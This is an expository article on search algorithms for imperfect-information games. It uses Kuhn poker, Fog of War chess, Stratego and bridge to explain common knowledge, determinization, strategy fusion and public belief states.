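# Search in imperfect-information games without common knowledge

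## Hidden information, equilibrium and common knowledge

Search is the computation a game-playing program does at its current position before it moves. The program tries out continuations, judges where they lead and picks a move accordingly. The idea is as old as computer chess. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess program that used search, Turochamp, in 1948, and search was a large part of the programs that later beat the best humans at chess and Go. In those games both players see the whole board, so game theorists call them games of perfect information. In a game of imperfect information, a player can have something the other cannot see, such as her cards, the types of her pieces or the move she has just made. Poker is the standard example, and problems in negotiation, business and defence are mostly more like poker than chess.

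Search came late to these games. The programs that beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker between 2017 and 2019 used search, but they first set up a calculation over the hands each player might hold. These methods depend on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, attribute the programs' success to the fact that in poker the set of situations that common knowledge leaves open is small enough to list. In many other games the set is far too large, and a line of work beginning around 2021 has looked for ways to search without common knowledge. Most of that work concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses.

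### A three-card game

Harold Kuhn published a very small poker game in 1950, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses it to introduce most of the concepts needed here. Each of two players puts one chip on the table and draws one card from a deck containing only a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays face down. The first player may check (pass) or bet one more chip. If she bets, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds. If she checks, the second player may also check, which ends the hand, or bet, and the first player must then call or fold. A player who folds gives up the chips on the table. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins them.

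The whole game forms a tree whose root is the start of the hand and whose branches are deals and actions. Each node is a *history*, the full sequence of actions and chance events leading to it. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, which makes thirty complete hands. A player must act at 24 of the histories. Each complete hand ends in a win or loss of one or two chips.

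A player never sees which history she is at. Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. The second player has either the jack or the king. Those are two different histories, but the first player has seen and done exactly the same things in both. They form one *infoset* (information set), the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart given what she has seen and done. She therefore has to act the same way throughout an infoset. The 24 decision histories of Kuhn's game fall into twelve infosets of two histories each.

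A *strategy* gives the probability of each action at each infoset. Here is a good one for the second player:

- with the king, always bet and always call
- with the queen, never bet, and call one bet in three
- with the jack, never call, but bet one time in three when the first player has checked

The last line is a bluff. A good reply for the first player is to check every card and then, if facing a bet, call with the king, fold the jack, and call with the queen one time in three.

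The *reach probability* of a history is the probability that play arrives there under given strategies. It is the product p(h) · x(h) · y(h) of the contributions of chance, the first player and the second player. In the earlier example, the first player holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Chance deals queen against jack one time in six and the second player bets a jack one time in three, so that history has reach probability 1/18. Queen against king also comes up one time in six, and the king always bets, which gives 1/6. The bet therefore comes from a king three times as often as from a jack. Calling wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, for an average of ¼ · 2 − ¾ · 2 = −1. Folding also loses one chip, so she is indifferent between the two and can mix them without doing worse. If the second player bluffed more or less often, the average for calling would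 change, even though her card, the bet and the rules would be the same.

These two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*: neither player can gain by changing only her own strategy. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to the second. In other equilibria the first player sometimes bets at once, but they all have the same value. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Schmid points out that someone who plays one from both seats equally often therefore cannot lose on average. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, which is a good reason for the theory to concentrate on two. An equilibrium in a game with hidden information may also need randomness, unlike in chess, where some deterministic strategy is always optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every deterministic strategy loses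 to some opponent.

*Exploitability* is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its best response. Suppose the second player never bets a jack but otherwise keeps to the strategy above. Now only kings bet, so the first player can safely fold every queen to a bet, which raises her average with the queen from −1/3 to 0. Her result with the jack doesn't change. With the king she does as well as before if she bets immediately, because the second player no longer bluffs when she checks. She holds the queen one hand in three, so she goes from losing 1/18 of a chip per hand to winning 1/18, and the exploitability of never bluffing is the difference, 1/9 of a chip.

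In a game this small, one can work out this number by hand. In 2015, the program Cepheus reduced it to about a thousandth of a big blind per hand in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Nobody can compute it for the largest games. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that even estimating the best response to a strategy is intractable in Stratego, so researchers have to use match results instead.

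The usual tool for finding an equilibrium is *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which has two strategies play each other repeatedly and adjusts both. At every infoset it stores a regret for each action, which is how much more the player would have earned so far by always taking that action there than by following her strategies. In each pass, CFR values every action at the infoset, weighting each history by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to it and leaving out the player's own part in getting there (hence "counterfactual"). It adds the difference between each action's value and the current strategy's value to that action's regret, and on the next pass the player takes actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In the example of the queen facing a bet, if every strategy starts as a coin flip, the opponent bets half the time with either the jack or the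 king, so each history has weight 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12. Calling is then worth 0, folding −1/6 and the coin flip −1/12. Calling therefore gets a regret of +1/12 and folding −1/12, so on the second pass the first player always calls. Later passes correct this overreaction as bluffing becomes unprofitable. The strategies from individual passes can keep swinging like this, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all passes provably converges to equilibrium. At each infoset, this average weights each pass by how often the player's own choices lead there.

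### Knowledge as a graph

An infoset describes what one player knows. Her best move also depends on what the opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent knows, including what the opponent knows about her. This knowledge can be represented by a graph whose vertices are histories, with an edge between two histories whenever at least one player cannot tell them apart. The graph needs infosets for the waiting player as well as the one about to move, although textbook game trees usually omit the waiting player's. It depends only on the rules, so two histories stay joined even if one of them would only arise through terrible play.

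Zhang and Sandholm's earlier paper, *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), illustrates the graph with a game in which chance draws n uniformly from 1 to N. The first player sees n/2 rounded down, and the second player sees (n+1)/2 rounded down. They then each choose heads or tails, for stakes that depend on n. The first player's infosets are {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on, and the second player's are {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and so on. Consecutive numbers share an infoset, alternately the second player's and the first player's, so the graph is a chain, 1–2–3–4–…–N.

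Suppose the first player sees a 1. She knows that n is 2 or 3. If it is 2, the second player is looking at {1,2}, and if it is 3, the second player is looking at {3,4}. So she has to reckon with a second player who thinks n might be 4, even though she herself knows it is not. That second player would in turn have to reckon with a first player holding {4,5}, who thinks n might be 5. Each round of this reasoning takes one more step along the chain. The *order-k knowledge set* of an infoset collects the histories reached from it by fewer than k steps:

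| Order | Set for the infoset {2,3} | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3} | The first player knows that n is in the set |
| 2 | {1,2,3,4} | The first player knows that the second player knows that n is in the set |
| 3 | {1,2,3,4,5} | The first player knows that the second player knows that the first player knows that n is in the set |

From there the set grows by one number per order, and only to the right, because 1 is the left end of the chain. The *common-knowledge set* contains every history reachable in any number of steps. Equivalently, it is the smallest set that is commonly known to contain the true history. Here it is the whole range from 1 to N.

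Suppose N is 100 and n is 3. Both players can see that n is not 100, and both know that the other can see it. The sentence "everyone knows that everyone knows that … n is not 100" stays true for 96 repetitions of "everyone knows". It fails at the 97th because 100 is 97 steps from 3, so it is not common knowledge that n is not 100. A calculation that covers the whole common-knowledge set must therefore include n = 100, even for a player who holds a 2 or a 3. The order-k set would contain only a handful of numbers, however large N is. Whether a program can safely ignore the other numbers is a separate question without a simple answer.

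Kuhn's game behaves differently. QJ denotes the deal of a queen to the first player and a jack to the second. The first player cannot tell QJ from QK, and the second cannot tell QK from JK. Continuing this way links all six deals in a ring, in the order QJ, QK, JK, JQ, KQ, KJ and back to QJ. A first player with the queen starts from two deals, QJ and QK. Order 2 adds JK and KJ, and order 3 covers all six. Both players see every bet, call and fold, so each action extends all six histories in the same way and leaves the ring unchanged. The same holds for Texas hold'em, where only the private cards are hidden. In the two-player game, the common-knowledge set never exceeds about 1.6 million pairs of hands.

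Poker programs usually find the common-knowledge set through the *public state*, which is everything an outside observer who sees only public events would know. The histories consistent with it can be listed without reasoning about what the players know about each other's knowledge, but they may include some that common knowledge rules out. Schmid constructs a case with four permitted deals: ace–ace, king–ace, king–king and queen–queen. A player dealt a queen knows that the other player also has one, and the other player knows the same about her, so their common-knowledge set contains only that deal. If the first player has an ace, the set contains the other three deals, which are linked by what each player considers possible. An observer who has seen only that cards were dealt must consider all four deals possible. In ordinary poker the two sets are the same.

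In this literature, "without common knowledge" therefore means that the players have no small set of positions that is commonly known to contain the true one. They still have common knowledge of the rules, the starting position and how each player's observations arise. The phrase also describes the algorithms, which never construct the common-knowledge set, whatever its size.

### Fog of War chess and Stratego

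Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, is chess in which each player sees only her own pieces and the squares they can legally move to. She sees an enemy piece only when she could capture it, which includes a pawn she could take *en passant*. If one of her pawns is blocked, she knows that it is blocked but not by what. She always knows her own legal moves. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and she is not told when her own king is under attack and may move it to a square where it can be captured. Stalemate, a draw in ordinary chess, is a loss for the stalemated player, because she has to move her king to a square where it can be captured.

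The hidden information here comes from the moves themselves. After White's first move, Black sees only the squares her own pieces can reach. White's piece cannot have moved to any of them, so all twenty possible first moves lie in one infoset. The knowledge graph quickly becomes complicated. Zhang and Sandholm's 2026 paper compares two positions reached after only two moves each, 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4. The boards look unrelated, but a computer search found that the shortest path between them has nine steps. If the first position is the true one, everyone knows that the second is not, and this remains true with up to eight repetitions of "everyone knows" but fails with nine. Both positions therefore belong to the same common-knowledge set, and later in a game such a set can hold 10¹⁸ positions. Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a related variant in which a player privately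 inspects a three-by-three patch of the board each turn, poses the same difficulty. On its website for the game, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory lists "almost no common knowledge" among the features that suit it to AI research.

Stratego is a war game on a board of ten by ten squares with two impassable lakes in the middle. Each player arranges 40 pieces on her own four rows. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. Players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square, and a piece that moves onto an enemy piece starts a battle. Both pieces are then revealed and the weaker one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. But the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, beats the strongest piece if the Spy attacks, and Bombs, which never move, destroy any attacker except a Miner. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

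In Stratego, as in poker, the moves are public. The results of battles are public too, and only the players' setups are hidden. The difficulty is the number of possible setups, which *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts above 10³³, against 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em. The knowledge graph has a simple shape because one player's setup places no restriction on the other's. The first player's infoset contains her own setup paired with every setup the opponent might have, and from there a single step along the second player's links reaches every possible pair. The order-2 set is therefore the whole common-knowledge set. Cutting off the orders of knowledge above 2 removes nothing in Stratego, whereas cutting off the higher orders removes almost everything in the number game.

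## Why perfect-information search gives wrong answers

A chess program can search from the current position because that position has a value, the result of best play by both sides. This value depends only on what can still happen, not on how the pieces got there, as long as the position includes castling rights and repetitions.

Minimax search uses this directly, working backwards from the ends of the game, where the rules give the result. At each node where the player moves, it takes the highest value below, and at each node where the opponent moves, it takes the lowest. If the game is too long for that, the program stops at some depth and uses estimates there. Monte Carlo tree search estimates similar values by simulation. Each simulated game follows a tree of positions that the program has already tried, favouring moves that have done well but sometimes trying neglected ones. It then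 adds a new position to the tree, finishes the game with random moves or takes an estimate from a neural network, and updates the averages along the path. In both methods, each node's value comes entirely from the part of the tree below it.

This no longer works with hidden information because, as Kroer and Sandholm (2020) explain in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, the tree does not split into parts that a program can solve using only what lies inside them. A very small game can show this.

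### Fixing a belief

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a biased version of matching pennies. The opponent chooses heads or tails, and the player then chooses without seeing the opponent's choice. The player wins 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails and nothing otherwise, and the opponent loses whatever the player wins.

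Let p be the probability that the opponent chose heads. The player then earns p on average by choosing heads and 2(1 − p) by choosing tails. These are equal at p = 2/3, so she should always choose heads if p is higher and always choose tails if it is lower. Similarly, if the player chooses heads with probability q, the opponent loses q on average by choosing heads and 2(1 − q) by choosing tails, and these are equal at q = 2/3. So in the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3, and the player wins 2/3 on average.

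A program searching from the player's decision needs a belief about which of the two possible histories occurred. Even with the equilibrium belief, p = 2/3, it finds that heads, tails and every mixture of them earn 2/3. If it breaks ties by taking the first move on its list, it always plays heads. An opponent who notices this switches to tails and the player wins nothing, so the strategy's exploitability is 2/3. CFR's regrets all stay at zero because both actions are worth the same at this belief, so it keeps its initial 50/50 strategy, which earns only 1/2 against an opponent who always chooses heads. With a belief slightly off 2/3, any correct solver returns a pure strategy.

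The program's belief was accurate, but its calculation ignored that the opponent chooses heads two times in three only because the player does so as well, and has no reason to continue if the player does something else. The same problem arises in Kuhn poker. At equilibrium, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip on average whether they call or fold, so nothing in that infoset determines that they should call one time in three.

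More accurate node values don't solve this problem. Equilibrium play is worth 2/3 to the player whether the opponent has chosen heads or tails, so an opponent who looks one move ahead sees no difference between the two moves, even with correct values. If the opponent always chooses heads, the player can win 1 instead of 2/3. Kroer and Sandholm found in experiments that a player with limited lookahead often got the value of the game if she knew the nodes' values in some equilibrium, but they also proved that this knowledge is not always enough. One fix is the gadget game, which gives the opponent a hypothetical chance to have acted differently earlier, so that the solution has to work under more than one belief.

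### Sampling the hidden information

An older approach avoids beliefs about strategies altogether and pretends that the hidden information is visible. Its names are determinization and perfect-information Monte Carlo. It calls each complete guess at the hidden information a *world*. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, set out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

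1. Sample a world from the player's current infoset.
2. For each legal move, make the move in that world and evaluate what follows by perfect-information search, as if all cards lay face up.
3. Add the result to that move's total.
4. Repeat until time runs out, then play the move with the best average.

Determinization is attractive because step 2 can use any fast solver built for perfect-information games. Bridge has very good solvers of this kind, and GIB, a bridge program Matthew Ginsberg introduced in 1998, got most of its strength from determinization. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, report that Ginsberg had described the bridge programs of a few years earlier as "hopelessly weak", and that by 2001 GIB was reputedly the strongest in the world and about as strong as human experts.

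Perfect-information search makes two errors, strategy fusion and non-locality, that remain however many worlds it samples. Frank and Basin identified both in a study of bridge, *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996; journal version 1998).

*Strategy fusion* is the error of combining plans for different worlds when the player can't tell which world she is in. Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely. A safe move earns 0.6. A risky move leads to a second choice, between a and b, which earns 1 if it matches the world and 0 if it does not. Perfect-information search samples worlds and solves each one separately. It follows the risky move with a in world A and with b in world B, earning 1 both times, so it values the risky move at 1 and chooses it. But the player still won't know the world when she makes the second choice. She has to choose the same way in both worlds and will be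 right half the time, so the risky move is worth only 0.5.

Long and colleagues point out that an overestimate like this causes a mistake only if a better move is available. If the safe move earned 0.4, the program would still estimate the risky move at twice its true value, but choosing the risky move would be correct.

Now add a third move: for a fee of 0.05, the player learns which world she is in before she makes the risky move.

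| Move | Value in world A | Value in world B | Sampling average | Actual worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Risky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look, then risky | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Looking first is by far the best of the three moves. Determinization values looking first correctly but still picks the risky move, which is the worst, because nothing is hidden in a sampled world. For the same reason, a move in Fog of War chess whose only purpose is to uncover squares would get no credit.

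*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives a real hand with this structure. The declarer, who plays both her own cards and her partner's exposed hand, has eight spades between the two hands, including every high one except the queen. She can win all four spade tricks if she guesses which opponent has the queen. With the cards face up, the guess is always right, so determinization predicts four tricks every time, although the real chance is about one in two. A program that bids on this estimate will bid too high. A good declarer would also play her other suits first, since the opponents' plays give clues about who holds the spades, but determinization gives a program no reason to do this.

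### Bluffing and hiding

In a sampled world, the opponent sees everything too. In Kuhn's game, if the second player holds the jack and the first player has checked, then in every sampled world the first player can see the jack and will call a bet, whether she holds the queen or the king. Betting therefore loses two chips and checking loses one, so a determinizing player never bluffs. If the first player holds the queen and faces a bet, she samples jacks and kings equally often. Calling averages 0 and folding gives −1, so she always calls.

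Long and colleagues measured how such a player does in the second seat. Against an equilibrium opponent she wins 0.056 chips a hand (1/18), as much as an equilibrium player would, so such a match would not reveal her weakness. Against an opponent who plays the best response, she loses 0.166. This response is simple enough to find by hand. The opponent bets every king, because she always calls with a queen, and folds queens and jacks to any bet, because she bets only with a king. Her exploitability is 2/9 of a chip, twice that of a player whose only fault is never bluffing.

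Determinization also fails to protect a player's private information, because it assumes there is none. In an example from Cazenave and Ventos, a program playing as declarer may discard the king of spades from its concealed hand. If all the cards were visible, the ace would always capture the king, so the king looks worthless. In a real game, the declarer could lead a small spade from the exposed hand, and the defender with the ace might well not play it, letting the king win the trick.

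Letting the opponent see everything can also make a program too pessimistic. In a game from Arjonilla and colleagues, the first player can leave at once, losing 0.6, or secretly choose rock, paper or scissors and have the opponent answer without seeing the choice. Playing is worth 0. In determinization, the opponent sees the choice and always beats it, so playing appears to be worth −1 and the program leaves. To fix this, Arjonilla and colleagues postpone the perfect-information step. Their program builds a small game of infosets down to some depth, treats positions as having perfect information only at the edge of that game, and solves it with a method that respects the infosets. They prove that a greater depth never increases the number of infosets that suffer from strategy fusion, and that in a finite game some depth removes strategy fusion completely. However, a deeper small game needs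 many more samples to fill in.

### Values that depend on other branches

*Non-locality* means that the right choice at a node can depend on parts of the tree that are not below it. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a player who can't see which of two worlds she is in, facing an opponent who can. In world 1, the opponent has a winning move and takes it. In world 2, that move would lose, so the opponent makes a different one, which gives the player a turn. The player must then choose between two actions, each of which is right in only one world. Uniform sampling gives the worlds equal weight, so she chooses at random. But she must be in world 2, because in world 1 the opponent would have taken the winning move, which is in a branch that is not below her node.

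A more accurate belief would be enough in that case, but an example that Cazenave and Ventos use shows that the best choice at one future node can also depend on the options at another. There are three equally likely worlds, which the opponent can tell apart and the player can't. The opponent moves to either node d or node e. At d the player has two options, one that wins only in world 1 and one that wins in worlds 2 and 3. At e the best she can do is win in world 1. If d is considered alone, the second option is better because it wins in two of the three worlds. But if she plans to choose it, the opponent will go to d in world 1 and to e in worlds 2 and 3, and she will never win. If she plans the first option at d instead, she wins in world 1 wherever the opponent goes.

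Cazenave and Ventos's own algorithm handles this by delaying the decision. At each node, it keeps every combination of winning worlds that no other option improves on, so it can choose between them higher in the tree. It still assumes that the opponents see all the cards. These errors hurt results on bridge problems from the start. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, 1998) reports that Monte Carlo sampling solved 66% of a large set of problems from an expert text, while a new algorithm called payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95% and found five mistakes in the text.

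### One tree for all the worlds

Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, addressed strategy fusion by building a single tree whose nodes are the searching player's infosets, whereas determinization with tree search builds a separate tree for each sampled world. Each simulation samples a world, then goes down the shared tree using only moves that are legal in that world. When it leaves the tree, it finishes the game with random moves and updates the averages along the path it took through the tree. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

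In the two-world example, simulations from A and B now reach the same node after the risky move. The averages for a and b both settle at 0.5, so the risky move also gets 0.5 and the program correctly chooses the safe one. Pooling the simulations also saves computation, since the program no longer searches the same moves in many trees.

The opponent's legal moves can differ between worlds. A winning move that exists in only one world out of a hundred should not count as a constant threat, but the usual rule for dividing trials between moves would try it far too often whenever it appeared. Cowling and colleagues therefore compare how often each move was tried with how often it was available. Another variant keeps a separate tree for each player, for games where a player sees only part of each opposing move. With a single tree, the search would let the player respond to details she can't observe.

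The method was tested on three games with 10,000 simulations per move. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with hidden pieces somewhat like Stratego, it beat determinization and won 30 of 64 games against experienced human players. In Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese card game, the two were about even, with the new method winning 42.3% of games and determinization 43.6%. Part of the reason the new method did no better is that its shared tree needs a branch for every leading play the opponents could make in any sampled deal. A single deal gives them about 88 such plays between them, but a thousand sampled deals contain about 1,500 different ones, so most of the simulations went to adding branches near the top of the tree.

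The third game was a form of noughts and crosses on a four-by-four board in which players can't see each other's marks. With over 1.5 seconds per move, the infoset methods got weaker relative to determinization as they got more time. The search samples the opponent's secrets but keeps the player's own fixed, so the simulated opponent behaves as if she knew the secrets the player had when the search began. In this game, an opponent who knows the position at a crucial moment can win, so a thorough search rates every move as a loss and chooses at random. Cowling and colleagues note that simply randomizing the player's own secrets would not solve this, because the player would then plan as if she were about to forget them.

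This largely removes strategy fusion, but the other problems remain. The method doesn't address non-locality, and it samples worlds uniformly, which amounts to assuming that the opponent has played at random so far. It also treats the opponent as knowing everything, so bluffs never work in the search. Cowling and colleagues left open whether any version converges to equilibrium.

Sampling a new world for every simulation takes much more computation when the search uses a neural network. In a search like that of AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, most of the computation is network evaluation. If every simulation samples a new world, the network has to evaluate each position along the path again, so the number of evaluations grows with the depth of the tree. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) instead samples five worlds at the start of each search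 and uses them throughout. Each simulation picks a path in the shared tree, plays it out in all five worlds, drops any world in which the path is illegal, and averages the network's evaluations over the rest. To choose the five, a second network compares 50 candidate worlds with what the player has observed and keeps the closest matches, a simple method related to the learned belief models in other recent work.

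They trained it on Phantom Go and Dark Hex, versions of Go and Hex in which the opponent's stones are invisible and a referee rejects illegal moves. The baseline was a determinizing version of AlphaZero, and both programs played the same pool of six opponents:

| Program | Phantom Go, 9×9 | Dark Hex, 11×11 |
|---|---|---|
| Determinization | 58.96% | 67.87% |
| Shared tree, random worlds | 76.90% | 60.80% |
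| Shared tree, selected worlds | 88.45% | 82.20% |

The full method gained 291 Elo points in Phantom Go and 136 in Dark Hex. The shared tree alone accounted for about half of the gain in Phantom Go, but in Dark Hex it did worse than determinization until the program also chose its worlds well. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the bigger board leaves many more worlds possible. A bad set of worlds can make a program lose consistently. In a small game that Aguilar Martín (2026) built for *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a determinizing program with a faulty list of possible states lost every game. The six opponents in the Phantom Go and Dark Hex tests were all earlier versions of the programs under comparison, so the results show relative strength and don't measure exploitability.

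### When the errors are cheap

Long and colleagues tried to explain why a method with such obvious faults had done so well in bridge and skat. They proposed that three properties of a game determine how much these faults weaken the method's play. *Leaf correlation* is the chance that neighbouring final outcomes are the same, so it is high when the last moves rarely change the result. *Bias* is how far the game favours one side. The *disambiguation factor* is how quickly infosets shrink during play.

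"Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search" tested determinization on small artificial games that varied in properties such as leaf correlation and disambiguation factor. The games were eight moves deep, with two moves at each node and eight possible worlds per player. For each combination of settings, determinization played an equilibrium strategy in 10,000 games, twice each. It did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last move often decided the outcome. If the last move always seems decisive, perfect-information search rates earlier moves as equally good, because any mistake appears fixable later. Determinization's advantage over random play grew with the disambiguation factor, which measures how quickly play reveals hidden information.

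Skat and hearts are in the region favourable to perfect-information search. Their leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and each card played reveals information, with a disambiguation factor of about 0.6. For games with skat's measurements, the predicted loss against equilibrium, based on the artificial trees, is only about 0.1 points per game on a scale from −1 to 1. A separate test on skat endgames with three tricks left found a loss of about 11 tournament points over 180 deals, where luck alone produces a standard deviation of 778. Kuhn poker is at the opposite extreme, with a disambiguation factor of 0 and a leaf correlation of 0.5.

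This is good evidence that the errors can be small, but, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit mistakes. Kuhn's game shows how much more a player can lose to an opponent that does. Infosets in the artificial games can also only shrink, whereas in Fog of War chess they can grow, because the opponent keeps making moves that the player doesn't see.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) addresses the first of these gaps. Legends of Code and Magic is a competition card game in which players build decks from randomly generated cards and then fight with them. A battle starts with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, plays from a neural network without search. Rubin measured Long and colleagues' three properties and found that the game resembles skat. Leaf correlation was high,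 bias was close to neutral, and the number of possible states dropped fast.

His program starts from a network that imitates the competition's runner-up. On each turn it lists promising plans for the whole turn and samples up to 384 possible combinations of the opponent's hand and deck. It plays out one reply by the opponent in each, scores the results with the network and carries out the plan with the best average. Rubin calls this essentially determinization, but it avoids some of the usual strategy fusion because, within the turn, it judges the same plan in every sampled world. The network also takes only one player's cards as input.

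Rubin fixed the settings and the number of games in advance and gave both sides the same decks, which ByteRL had drafted. Over 10,000 games with 200 milliseconds per move, the program won 51.35% (95% confidence interval 50.37% to 52.33%). The same network without search won 26.8%. A version that knew the opponent's deck and had learned from ByteRL's own games won 60.4% of 500 games. These matches cover only the battle, not deck drafting, and the program used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, above the competition's limit of 256 megabytes.

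He then tested exploitability by training an attacker against a fixed version of each program. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL, but only 61.9% against the search with 16 sampled worlds and 69.3% against the search with 64. So in this game a theoretically unsound search made the program harder to exploit as well as stronger. However, he ran each attack only once, and the search versions he attacked sampled fewer worlds than the one in the 10,000-game match. The search also still lost well over half its games to the attacker, and the best possible opponent might beat it more often.

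## Public belief states and the value of a belief

With hidden information, the value of a position depends on the strategies that led to it, so researchers made search work by adding a summary of those strategies to the position. The result, called a *public belief state*, consists of the public state and both players' ranges. A player's *range* lists how much her own choices contribute to the probability of reaching each infoset she might be in.

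The reach probability of a history h is p(h) · x(h) · y(h), where x(h) is the first player's factor and y(h) is the second player's. Each player's factor is the same for all histories in one of her infosets, so x and y can be written as lists with one entry per infoset. If s is the public state, the public belief state is β = (s, x, y), with x and y as these lists. The probability of h given β is p(h) · x(h) · y(h), divided by the sum of the same product over all histories consistent with s. Schmid points out that this representation is compact. At the start of a hand of Texas hold'em, two 1,326-entry lists together describe a distribution over 1.6 million pairs of hands.

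A public action changes only one of the lists. When the second player acts, Bayes' rule multiplies each entry of y by the probability that her strategy takes that action at that infoset, and x stays the same. In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker given earlier, the first player checks every card, so after her check every entry in both ranges is still 1. The second player then bets:

| Second player's card | Range before the bet | Probability of betting | Range after the bet | Share of all bets |
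|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Queen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The same two ranges give the first player a different belief for each card she might hold. With the queen, she should think the other player has the jack one time in four. With the king, she knows the bet is a bluff, and with the jack, she knows she is beaten. Her own range has not changed, but an outside observer should now think she has the king only one time in eight, because the other player probably has it.

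This update needs the second player's whole strategy, including how often she would have bet with cards she does not hold. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) assume that the players' strategies are common knowledge, and they explain the consequence with a thought experiment. Two players each get one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In the modified game, only a referee sees the cards. On her turn, a player announces the probability of each action with each possible card, 156 numbers in all, and the referee chooses an action using the numbers for her real card. Everyone hears the announcement and can update both ranges, so neither player has private information. This is a perfect-information game whose positions consist of the public events and the 104 probabilities in the two ranges, and it is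 strategically identical to the original.

### What a hand is worth

In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value under optimal play, as a chess position does. Search also requires the value of each infoset within that state, and these values can differ from one equilibrium to another.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs with a jack with probability b, so that her range after a bet is b, 0, 1. A first player with the queen gets −1 by folding and (2b − 2)/(1 + b) by calling, which are equal at b = 1/3. Her best reply determines what the second player's cards are worth:

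| Bluffing probability | Best reply with the queen | Value of the betting jack | Value of the betting king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Fold | −1/2 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Fold, call or any mixture | Between −2 and −1/2 | Between 1 and 3/2 |
| Above 1/3 | Call | −2 | 3/2 |

A tiny change in the range around b = 1/3 therefore changes the value of the jack by a chip and a half. The value of the whole public belief state doesn't jump, and approaches 5/8 of a chip to the second player from either side of b = 1/3. Schmid finds the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors and notes that infoset values jump only at such critical points. He also proves that after a small change in the ranges, the old strategy is still nearly optimal and gives nearly the old values. This matters because a neural network cannot reproduce a jump exactly but can learn the values of a nearly optimal strategy.

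The network needs both ranges as input. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues, a network that takes only the public actions estimates the value of a position that has no definite value.

### Stopping before the end of the game

Most games are too long to search to the end, so a program must assign values to the leaves of its search tree. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) show why equilibrium values of single histories are not enough. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 2 points and the loser loses 2 if either player chooses scissors. The first player chooses secretly, and then the second player chooses. In equilibrium, both choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

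Against that mix, rock gains 2 points from scissors 20% of the time and loses 1 to paper 40% of the time, for an average of 0. Paper and scissors also average 0, so all three histories after the first player's move have the value 0. If she searches one move ahead and puts these values at the leaves, every strategy looks equally good, as in biased matching pennies, because the zeros assume that the second player keeps to 40/40/20. Even always choosing rock looks as good as the rest, though an opponent who notices can play paper and win a point every time.

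The value of the public belief state contains the missing information. Let r, p and s be the first player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. She earns p − 2s on average against rock, 2s − r against paper and 2r − 2p against scissors. The opponent chooses the move that gives her the least, so the value of the belief is the lowest of the three. Because 2(p − 2s) + 2(2s − r) + (2r − 2p) is always zero, the lowest is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only at 40/40/20. A search that values the belief instead of the separate histories can therefore find the right mix.

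### A value for every infoset

A program can train a network that takes the public state and both ranges and returns a value for every infoset of both players, then run CFR on the part of the game above the depth limit. Each CFR pass changes the strategies and therefore the ranges at the leaves, so the program must query the network again.

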